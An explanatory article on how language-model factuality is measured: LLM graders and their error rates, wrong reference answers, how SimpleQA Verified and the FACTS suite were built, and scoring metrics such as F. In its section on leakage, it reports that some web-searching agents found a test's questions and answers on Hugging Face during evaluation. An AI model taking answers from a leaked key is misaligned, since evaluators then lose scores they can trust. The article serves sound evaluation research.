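# Measuring Factuality: Telling Agreement with Verified Facts from Agreement with a Grader

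## What a factuality score measures

A factuality score is an estimate, usually a percentage, of how often a language model's statements about the world are true. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so a reader can't tell them apart by tone, and someone has to check the statements and count how many are true.

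One language model answers a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and usually a second one is prompted to decide whether each answer is correct. Papers call the second model an "LLM judge" or an "autorater"; "grader" covers both. The score is the share of answers that the grader accepted. It directly measures model-judged alignment, where "alignment" means only that the answers match what a grader accepts, not the better-known sense related to AI safety.

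Exact matching, in which a program compares each answer with a stored one, is simpler than using a grader but fails when models answer in their own words. A program searching for the string "October 23, 2018" rejects "23 Oct. 2018" and accepts "certainly not October 23, 2018". *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models, keeps exact matching as a first pass on search questions and sends only the misses to a grader, which recovers correct answers that are worded differently. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking methods, points out that a text can be wrong and still score high on looser measures, which count shared words or compare meanings numerically. For example, one wrong digit in a date barely changes the word overlap.

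People can do all of this, but it takes time and money. A model can grade a hundred thousand answers overnight. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a model called GLM 5.2 to score the factual accuracy of every response in its sample, citing its low cost at scale.

### From a fact to a score

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The fact of who received it holds whether or not anyone wrote it down. The reference answer is a record of that fact. An annotator entered "Michio Sugeno" with a link to a supporting web page, and another annotator, who had not seen that answer, arrived at the same name. A ChatGPT model then compares the tested model's answer with the reference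 and returns a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Averaging the verdicts gives the score, which was 38.2% correct for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Errors can enter at every step between the fact and the score. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have a wrong reference answer or are ambiguous. Labels that come from models can be less reliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspect items from a factuality test whose makers had kept a label only when two model graders agreed on it, and found that about half of the 20 were mislabeled. A better grader does not fix such errors, because even a grader that follows its instructions perfectly will mark a true answer wrong if the reference is false.

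The grader also makes mistakes. To check SimpleQA, a third annotator answered 1,000 of its questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15. If every answer it accepted was correct, it wrongly rejected under 2% of the correct answers, which is very good, but more than a quarter of its rejections were wrong.

A factuality score is an average, so it depends on which questions are included and how abstentions (responses that decline to answer) are counted. Annotators kept a SimpleQA question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so GPT-4o's 38.2% is its share of correct answers on deliberately hard questions, not the rate at which it answers correctly in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of factuality tests from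 Google, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat its GPT-5 by 57.0% to 55.7% over all questions in one test. Over only the questions that each model attempted, GPT-5 won by 64.3% to 58.2%. Both comparisons used the same verdicts on individual answers.

Asking more questions will average out the random errors in a factuality score but not the systematic ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random errors make repeated measurements disagree, which is a problem of reliability, while systematic errors push measurements away from the concept they should capture, which is a problem of validity. A consistent grader can still be inaccurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that when a grader's errors cluster together, they can even raise a standard statistic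 of consistency.

### What the verdict rests on

In SimpleQA, a grader compares each answer with a reference answer. The FACTS suite includes a test of the same design for parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. For the FACTS test, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with the reference three times, and the score averages the three grades.

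Another part of FACTS, called Grounding, compares responses with a document instead of a reference answer. The tested model receives the document and a request, such as to summarize it or answer a question about it, and two graders check whether the document supports every informative claim in the response. Other tests supply no document, so the grader or a program working with it retrieves evidence from the web.

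The grounding and parametric tests measure different things, and they can rank models differently. On Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. On the parametric questions, Gemini 3 Pro led 76.4% to 63.2%. The headline FACTS Score averages these two tests with one on web search and one on images, so it doesn't show whether a model remembers well or sticks to its documents.

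The third possibility is to give the grader only the question and the answer. The grader then relies on its own parametric knowledge, so the score is the share of one model's statements that another model labels true. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the grader will label it true.

A grader given a reference may still rely on memory, so an evaluation's description doesn't always show which of the three set-ups it uses in practice. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping correct references for wrong ones. For example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might change from "Gianluigi Buffon" to the name of someone who never played football. The grader was still told to mark answers against the reference provided. Half of the answers matched it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On science questions with randomly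 swapped references, the share of GPT-4o's verdicts that were correct fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It did better with plausible wrong references, at 77.1%. GPT-5's share fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the random swaps.

GPT-4o may have been sensible to overrule the swapped references, since they were false, but a grader that does this from memory can also overrule true references where its memory is wrong. The evaluator would then get scores based on the grader's memory instead of the carefully prepared references. The gap between the two models suggests that this behavior varies by grader and is not a fixed property of the method, so each grader should be tested for it.

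### Truth, support and preference

A claim can be supported by a document and still be false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data, some of it deliberately false, into sentences. A grader then scored how faithfully the sentences rendered the data, from 1 to 5. Sentences from the false data scored only 0.049 lower than sentences from the true data. A faithfulness measure should behave this way, but it means that a text can score high and still be full of false statements. Sources also contradict each other. Wei and colleagues found two reputable websites with different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, so either date has support even though at most one is right.

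A grader may also reject a true statement because the reference doesn't support it. Reference answers are short, and models often elaborate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares graders under different instructions, using 900 answers that people had labeled for factual correctness. One instruction asked, in effect, whether the reference supported everything in the answer. Under it, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had found correct. Under an instruction to reject only contradictions and false specifics, it rejected 40. The answers, references and grader were the same in both cases, so the two results measure different things, even though an evaluator could report either as "factuality".

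Human preference is an even less direct measure of factuality. Public "arenas" have users choose the better of two anonymous answers, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that the resulting rankings "do not directly measure factual accuracy". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) fact-checked a small sample of conversations in which people had chosen between answers. Two users had picked the answer with the most mistakes, and another regarded factually correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a larger dataset points the same way. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search and checked the citations in roughly 800 of the conversations. Citations that supported their claims were associated with more votes (a coefficient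 of 0.285 in the statistical model), but so were irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). Users seem to reward the appearance of sourcing, though the analysis is correlational and a language model classified the citations.

Evaluators often test graders against "human judgment", which can mean that a person checked the answer against a source or just that a person liked it. A test of factuality needs verified labels, which come only from people who checked a source.

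### A hundred answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 true and 30 false. The grader accepts 60 of the true answers and 12 of the false ones.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is true | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Answer is false | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

True accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here 70%. Judged accuracy is the share that the grader marks correct, here 72%. The two figures differ by only two points, even though the grader got 22 of the 100 verdicts wrong. It rejected 10 correct answers and accepted 12 incorrect ones, and these mistakes nearly cancel in the average.

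Sensitivity and specificity measure the grader's two kinds of mistake separately. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, which is 60 out of 70 here, or 86%. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. This grader is fairly good at recognizing correct answers but poor at catching incorrect ones, which can't be seen by comparing its score of 72% with the true accuracy of 70%.

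The four quantities fit together in one equation, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses to show why the raw score is biased:

judged accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

With the numbers above, judged accuracy is 0.70 × 0.857 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.72, which is close to the true 70% only by luck. With the same grader error rates, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a judged accuracy of 81%, and one that is right 40% of the time gets 58%. The 50-point difference between these models shrinks to 23 points because the judged score is too low for the first and far too high for the second.

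A grader can match the true accuracy on average even if it ignores the answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the grader accepts each answer with a probability of 70%, its expected judged accuracy is also 70%, but on average 42 of its verdicts are wrong. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is zero for this grader and 0.46 for the one in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a grader that accepts everything. Its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity is zero, and every model it grades scores 100%.

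Real graders can also come close to or match a human annotator's overall share of bad answers while getting many individual labels wrong. Valjakka and colleagues scored 300 answers from the model Llama-3-8B with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference. Its share of bad answers differed from the annotator's by one answer in 300, but 101 of its labels were wrong. GPT-5-nano, under one of the instructions, matched the annotator's share exactly and got 48 labels wrong, so the overall shares don't show that BERTScore made about twice as many mistakes.

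The FACTS leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader in its Grounding test. Cheng and colleagues compared this grader with human ratings on 320 responses. Their published precision and recall imply that people accepted 252 of the responses (79%) and the grader accepted 245 (77%), but that the two disagreed on 77. The same figures imply that the grader accepted 35 of the 68 responses that people rejected.

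## Building a set of questions with verified answers

A reference set is a collection of questions whose answers someone has checked against sources. To build one, an evaluator chooses a domain, writes questions that have one stable answer, finds independent sources and resolves any conflicts between them. The evaluator then decides how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct, removes duplicates, reads through the remaining questions and records the set's date.

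SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 question set, is a good example of these steps because a second team later corrected it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
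| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Settle conflicting sources (non-numeric answers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Settle conflicting sources (numeric answers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
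| Drop questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the attempted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted about 99% of the final set, so its score is close to plain accuracy. Only the questions and references change between rows, not the model. Settling conflicts and adding ranges raised its score by 4.4 points, more than any other part of the clean-up. Yet only 145 of the 3,326 discarded questions were removed because their sources disagreed.

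### Choosing the domain and wording the questions

The choice of domain determines what the score measures. Wei and colleagues classified SimpleQA's questions by topic only after collecting them, and the mix was uneven. Dates made up 32.8% of the answers, so a model that is unusually bad at dates would get a low overall score. Haas and colleagues rebalanced the set, and dates make up 22% of the new version, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on its own runs of the test.

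For the parametric part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues began with questions that many users had shown interest in, then picked those on the least frequent topics, since popular topics tend to be easy. Neither the initial questions nor the ones they picked are a random sample of what people ask. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot misleads its users has to sample questions from real use and keep the easy ones.

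A question should have exactly one right answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so SimpleQA required annotators to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to write "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". One of the FACTS questions about images shows a locomotive and asks what year "it" was introduced. The reference answer is 1949. One model answered that the design dated from 1939 and this particular engine from 1945, and the grader marked a contradiction. But "introduced" could refer to the design, the engine or its entry into service with a railway, so the verdict depends on which meaning is assumed.

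The answer also has to stay the same over time. A question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* needs a season number, because new episodes can change the answer. Wei and colleagues didn't let annotators just add "as of 2023", because they thought this would make the questions contrived. Questions that break such rules are easy to miss in practice. Three annotators checked the public FACTS question "cristian mijares record", whose reference is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer, so the reference goes out of date if he fights again.

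### Finding independent sources

For each SimpleQA question, both annotators had to supply links, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the links covered at least two different websites. This guards against a single bad page, but two websites aren't necessarily independent. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and many other sites copy from it. If Wikipedia has a birth year wrong, a second site may have copied the error. Comparing domain names can't reveal this, so someone has to trace both figures to their origins, which is slow.

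Cheng and colleagues used a cheaper procedure for the parametric questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question using web search, and the researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the draft. Three annotators then judged whether the draft was correct. They were told to look beyond the supplied page and to reject disputed answers. When an annotator proposed a correction, a new annotator reviewed it.

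Confirming an answer takes less work than finding one, but it is a weaker check. SimpleQA's two annotators worked separately, so their agreement was evidence that the answer was correct. An annotator who sees "Corpus Christi, Texas" next to a question about a musician's hometown will probably search for Corpus Christi and find pages that mention it. Three annotators who start from the same draft answer may all be misled in the same way.

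Some references will be wrong however careful the procedure, so the evaluator should check a sample to estimate how many. In the SimpleQA check of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues excluded the grader's mistakes and found that 41 of the third annotator's answers differed from the reference. In 13 of these cases, the annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 were due to faults in the data. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

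The true rate of such faults is between about 2% and 4% if sampling error is the only source of uncertainty. It could be higher, because the check misses any error that the third annotator repeated. If all three annotators relied on the same false page, their answers agreed and the error stayed in the question set.

### Settling conflicts between sources

To find disagreements between sources that annotators might not notice, Haas and colleagues had several models with web search look up each answer, then compared the results with the original links. For non-numeric answers, they corrected the reference where they could and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers. For numeric answers, a model that could run code checked whether every source's figure was within 5% of the reference, which led them to remove another 44 questions.

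Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.1 after 101 questions were removed and some of the other reference answers were corrected. If the corrections made little difference, the model had matched the reference on only about 31% of the removed questions, compared with 56% of those that stayed. Some of the answers marked wrong on the removed questions were probably true, or at least supported by a reputable source.

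Together the two steps removed 12% of the 1,218 questions, about four times the error rate Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are compatible, because a conflict between sources doesn't mean the reference is false, and several search models will find conflicts that one annotator would miss. How Haas and colleagues chose the 1,218 questions probably also contributed to the difference, as explained below.

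An evaluator who finds a conflict can correct the reference, accept more than one answer or drop the question. Dropping the question is the safest choice for the reference set, but dropping many shifts the set toward well-documented, undisputed facts. Models are likely to do better on these than on the contested facts that users also ask about.

### Deciding how close a number has to be

SimpleQA's original grading instructions required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure. A model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was therefore marked wrong, because the reference was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numeric reference, here 8,199 to 8,365, so the same answer would be marked correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4, equivalent to about 20 more correct answers.

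They mostly based the width of the range on the size and kind of number. Small counts, up to about 50, and numbers that allow no approximation have to be exact. Numbers up to about 10,000 usually get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. Of the 201 cases they classified, 44% required an exact match, 42% got the smaller margin and 6% got the larger one. The rest were codes or identifiers, or contained errors.

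This is easy to apply but crude, because a large number isn't always uncertain. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, with a range of 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model that answered 2,111,532 deserves credit, but the range would also accept a guess off by 100,000. Another question asks for the length of a 1989 cycling race, with a reference of 105 km and a range of 103 to 107. A model answered that the organizers had cut the race to 103 km because of extreme heat, and under the new range this counts as correct whether or not the claim about the heat is true.

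The range of accepted values for a numeric answer should depend on how far good sources differ. If three reputable sources give a lake's area as 580, 583 and 590 square kilometers, the range should cover those values. If there is one official count, the range can be narrow even when the count is in the millions.

### Removing duplicates and reviewing by hand

SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, along with clusters on Indian vehicle registration codes and episodes of *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that the paid annotators' incentives caused this repetition, since writing ten questions from one template is quicker than writing ten different ones.

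The team removed overly similar questions in three passes. The first kept only one question per source page. The second removed questions whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, were too close together. The third compared the questions' wording, giving more weight to rare words, and the team reviewed the closest matches by hand. This caught pairs that share unusual words, such as the questions on registration codes.

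Removing 1,662 near-duplicates lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than a point, so they had not distorted its average much. But they made the set look more informative than it was. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way with 4,326 unrelated questions, and about 3 points with 1,000. A model that is weak on Colombian municipalities will miss many of the 119 questions about them together, so the original set's margin was larger than 1.5 points.

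Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions to respect crawler restrictions, a reason unrelated to accuracy. These questions had sources on websites whose owners use a standard file to specify how crawlers from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic may use the content. Removing such questions could make a set slightly easier, since the remaining sources are the ones that models are most likely to have trained on, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by only 0.6 points.

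The team also reviewed the final set by hand. Some of the original links were dead or irrelevant, including one that led to an NFT. Some questions asked for a month and year when the reference answer gave only a year or a full date. A strict grader could reject a correct answer because of this mismatch, and comparing sources would not reveal the problem because the sources agree.

### How a wrong reference changes the score

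Suppose that 3% of the references are wrong and that the grader follows them faithfully. A model that answers every question truthfully will then score only 97%. More generally, let *b* be the share of wrong references, *a* the model's accuracy on the other questions, and *s* the share of the wrong references that the model happens to repeat. Then:

score = (1 − *b*) × *a* + *b* × *s*

The second term raises a model's score when it repeats the reference's errors. Suppose *b* is still 3%. Model A is right on 90% of all the questions and never repeats a false reference, so it scores 87.3%. Model B is right on 89% of the questions with correct references and repeats every false one. It is right on 86.3% of all the questions, 3.7 points below Model A, but it scores 89.3%, 2 points above Model A.

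Annotators look up answers on the same web pages that models train on, so when a popular page is wrong, the annotator and the model can both pick up its error. A model is therefore likely to repeat some false reference answers, though no real model will repeat all of them. Wrong reference answers also favor models that learned what popular pages contain over models that learned the truth elsewhere, rather than affecting all models equally as random noise would.

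### Keeping only the hard questions

Test makers usually discard questions that current models can answer, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. This also raises the share of questions whose reference answers are wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, and a model is marked wrong on all 30 because its answers, true or not, don't match them. The model also misses 40% of the other 970 questions, which is 388. If the evaluator keeps only the questions marked wrong, 418 remain, and the share with wrong references rises from 3% to about 7%.

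With *m* as the share of good questions that the model misses, the new share of bad references is:

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*)

Filtering with a stronger model makes the problem worse, unless people check the questions again afterwards. If the model misses only 10% of the good questions, 24% of the references in the remaining set are bad, and if it misses 5%, 38% are bad.

The same arithmetic applies to a list of one model's errors on a finished test. If a model misses 5% of the good questions and 3% of the references are bad, more than a third of its apparent errors come from bad references, so reading those errors is an efficient way to find them. The ones to read first are those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference. The models may all have learned the same falsehood, so someone still has to check a source.

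Filtering by difficulty may help explain why Haas and colleagues removed so many questions over conflicting sources. Whenever they had to choose among similar questions before checking for conflicts, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. This would have raised the share of bad references among the 1,218 questions they checked.

Their last cut was much milder. After settling the conflicts, they dropped only the 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly. This raises the share of bad references by at most a factor of 1.07. It also explains the final drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without any decline in the model's knowledge or the quality of the references. If the model had answered all 73 correctly, removing them would lower its score from 58.4 to about 55.4, close to its actual score of 55.6.

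A difficulty filter can also be unfair to the models used for filtering, because it selects questions they failed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of the Claude model in the filter, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wasn't used for filtering, scored 2.9 points higher. Scores for Google's models didn't fall significantly, so being related to a filter model doesn't always lower a model's score.

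To filter the parametric questions, Cheng and colleagues used five open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than the models they meant to rank. They kept only the questions that all five failed to answer. At that stage an answer counted as correct if it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's draft, so a question with a false draft answer was likely to survive the filter. People checked the answers after the filtering, which is the right order. In the FACTS test of web search, people verified the answers first, and the team then removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so any errors the raters had missed made up a larger share of the remaining answers.

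### Generating questions and claims from text

Writing and checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so some teams start from a text they trust and have a model write questions about it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built PreciseWikiQA, a set of 5,000 questions, this way in *HalluLens*. They picked one section from each of 5,000 Wikipedia pages marked "good quality". A model wrote a question answerable from each section, then extracted the answer in a separate step. The team discarded questions with answers longer than ten words.

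When Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the generated answers, 97.2% were correct. That is about as accurate as SimpleQA, with far less human work. They sorted pages into ten groups by how central they are in Wikipedia's network of links and drew 500 from each, rather than keeping the questions that models miss. Facts on obscure pages tend to be harder for models, but their reference answers need not be less accurate.

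The method's weakness is that it relies on one Wikipedia section as the only authority. Bang and colleagues wanted to know whether models contradict their training data, which they distinguish from whether models are right about the world. For their purpose, repeating an error from Wikipedia is not a failure. If an evaluator reuses the method to measure factuality, the same error is scored as correct, which is the shared error in the formula above.

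For the FACTS search test, Cheng and colleagues used 1,884 questions. People wrote 328 of them, and the other 1,556 were generated from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of linked facts. Many of them chain several facts together. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, and its reference answer is 5821. Chaining makes errors more likely. If each of three facts is right 99% of the time, the combined answer is right only about 97% of the time. Three raters checked every question, and Cheng and colleagues kept only those whose answers all three found correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

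An evaluator may also want true and false claims instead of questions, for example to test a grader. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) starts from a database entry, such as one that gives the musician Paul Mounsey's birthplace as Scotland. A model paraphrases a sentence that states this fact, then writes a false version with "Ireland" in place of "Scotland". In a manual check of 100 of the supposedly true sentences, 99 were true, though with a sample this small the real error rate could be as high as 5%. LLM-Oasis applies a similar idea to longer texts. Its makers extract claims from Wikipedia passages, falsify some of them, and have a model write a true and a false version of each passage.

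This method can produce as many false claims as needed, each with a known error. But a replacement may turn out to be true. A person has one birthplace but may have had several occupations, so changing "singer" to "producer" doesn't reliably make a claim false. Invented errors may also differ from the ones models make in real answers. A grader that catches "Ireland" might miss a subtler mistake, so high accuracy on these claims doesn't guarantee high accuracy on real answers.

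### Dating the set and keeping it out of training data

Even a correct reference answer can go out of date. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data up to September 2023 that says the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This was true when the training data ended but false after the 2024 Paris games. Wording questions so that their answers stay the same over time prevents most of these cases, but historians still revise dates and agencies revise statistics. An evaluator should therefore record when someone last checked each reference and keep a copy of the source page from that day. If a conflict appears later, this record is needed to tell whether the reference was wrong when it was checked or has since gone out of date.

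The testing procedure needs a date too. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models tested on SimpleQA Verified that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and it retired the scores it had measured without this instruction. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined 2%. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, even though the 1,000 questions are the same.

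A question set also decays through leakage. Once questions and answers are public, they can end up in training data, and a model can then recall the answers from the test itself. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with SimpleQA Verified and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. According to Bang and colleagues, leakage has already spoiled TruthfulQA, an older set about common misconceptions that also contains wrong references. Leakage makes wrong references more harmful because a model that has memorized the answers repeats the false ones too, which moves *s* in the formula above toward 1.

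One defense is to keep part of the set secret. The FACTS parametric test has 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones, and the search test has 890 public and 994 private. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) says that Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, holds the private questions and runs the tests. If the two parts are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public part has probably been exposed to those questions. The published scores average the two parts, so they don't show this difference. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the private questions for wrong reference answers.

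PreciseWikiQA publishes a method for generating questions instead of a fixed set. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, so there is no fixed answer key to memorize. Over three runs, models' results varied by about one percentage point on average, which is small enough to compare most models but not those with similar scores. The new reference answers are also unchecked each time, so the evaluator has to rely on an error rate measured on an earlier sample.

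Neither secrecy nor a training cutoff helps if the model can find the answer key during the test. Scale Labs' *Search-Time Data Contamination* found that some agents that search the web retrieved the test's questions and answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, and further experiments suggested that Hugging Face may not be the only source of leaks. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly. This could be because the reference answers agree with the web, but some of the models may have found the answer key.

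Scores on the set have risen quickly, even without tools. Google DeepMind reports 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later in 2025. Newer models have scores on a different test without tools, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, whose questions a model generated from academic and industry sources. This test originally had 6,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the current version as having 3,000, all private. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 67%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so this score doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.1 knows less than Gemini 3 Pro.

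## Grading short answers against a reference

A grader receives each question with its reference and the tested model's answer, and returns one of three verdicts. Wei and colleagues defined these verdicts for SimpleQA, and their grading prompt has become the usual one for short answers. An answer is "correct" if it contains everything in the reference and contradicts none of it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference, even in a hedged way. It is "not attempted" if it leaves out some or all of the reference but contradicts none of it.

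For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that gives his name and the minutes of his goals is graded correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect because it adds a wrong name to the right one. A response that advises looking it up on the internet is graded as not attempted.

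Much of the prompt deals with wording. The grader should ignore capitalization and misspelled names, and it should accept "San Francisco" when the reference is "San Francisco, California". If the reference includes more than the question requires, the answer needs only the required part. The grader replies with a single letter and no explanation, which takes little compute but leaves no record of why it rejected an answer.

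In an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 100 answers from each of the grader's three verdicts and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.4%. The sample also had equal numbers of the three verdicts, unlike a real run.

### Accuracy, attempts and F

The three verdicts give two percentages. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves out the ones it declined. F is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number, so a model can't get a high F by answering one easy question and declining the rest. With *C* correct answers, *I* incorrect ones and *N* not attempted:

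overall accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *I* + *N*)

accuracy on attempted questions = *C* / (*C* + *I*)

F = 2*C* / (2*C* + 2*I* + *N*)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 20. Its overall accuracy is 40%, its accuracy on attempted questions is 50%, and its F is 0.44. If it also declines 20 of the 40 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 67% and its F to 0.50, even though it answers no more questions correctly.

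The second version is better for users because it gives half as many wrong answers. But it gives no more correct ones, so its higher F doesn't show a gain in knowledge. The higher F also depends on the model being able to identify its wrong answers. If it declined 20 of its 80 attempts at random, it would lose about 10 correct answers and its F would drop to about 0.38.

F can also reward guessing. One more guess raises F on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F, so a model with an F of 0.44 gains by guessing whenever it has a better than 22% chance. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with spotting this problem, suggest an alternative that avoids it. A correct answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *p* / (1 + *p*),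 which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it makes the evaluator state how bad a wrong answer is.

Models with nearly the same F can behave very differently. In Haas and colleagues' results on SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 has an F of 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 28.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 4 answered about 19 correctly and 16 incorrectly and declined the other 65. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 28 correctly and 69 incorrectly and declined 3. If evaluators publish all three counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

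### Answers that confuse the grader

Models rarely reply with just a name or a date. To find the replies that SimpleQA's grader handled badly, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times. They set the grader's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a high value so that its grades for borderline answers would vary between runs. Then they read the answers whose grades varied most and found four recurring kinds of answer.

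Some answers were right but added detail. One question asks who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, and the reference is Sri Prakasa. A model gave his name but added that he served until May 1950, which conflicts with the dates in the question. Other answers gave numbers close to the reference. In one reference, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, while a model's answer was three a minute, or 180 an hour. The grades for both kinds of answer varied between "correct" and "incorrect".

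In the remaining kinds of case, the grader was inconsistent about whether the model had attempted the question. One model, asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, replied that it could find no such player and suggested possible reasons. Another was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, for which the reference answer is 7. It replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there a long time.

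This method takes little human effort, since people read only the most contested answers, but it can't find errors that the grader makes every time. The contested answers are still worth reading. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that unstable verdicts fall mostly on correct answers. When they let graders return "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers given that verdict were correct, so an evaluator who drops such cases mostly discards correct answers.

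Haas and colleagues then revised the prompt, which grew from 963 to 1,124 words. The acceptable ranges for numbers replaced the rule about the last significant figure. The grader now ignores any part of a response that doesn't answer the question, unless it contradicts the reference. A response that mentions several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. The new prompt also has more examples of responses that decline to answer, including statements that the model can't find the information.

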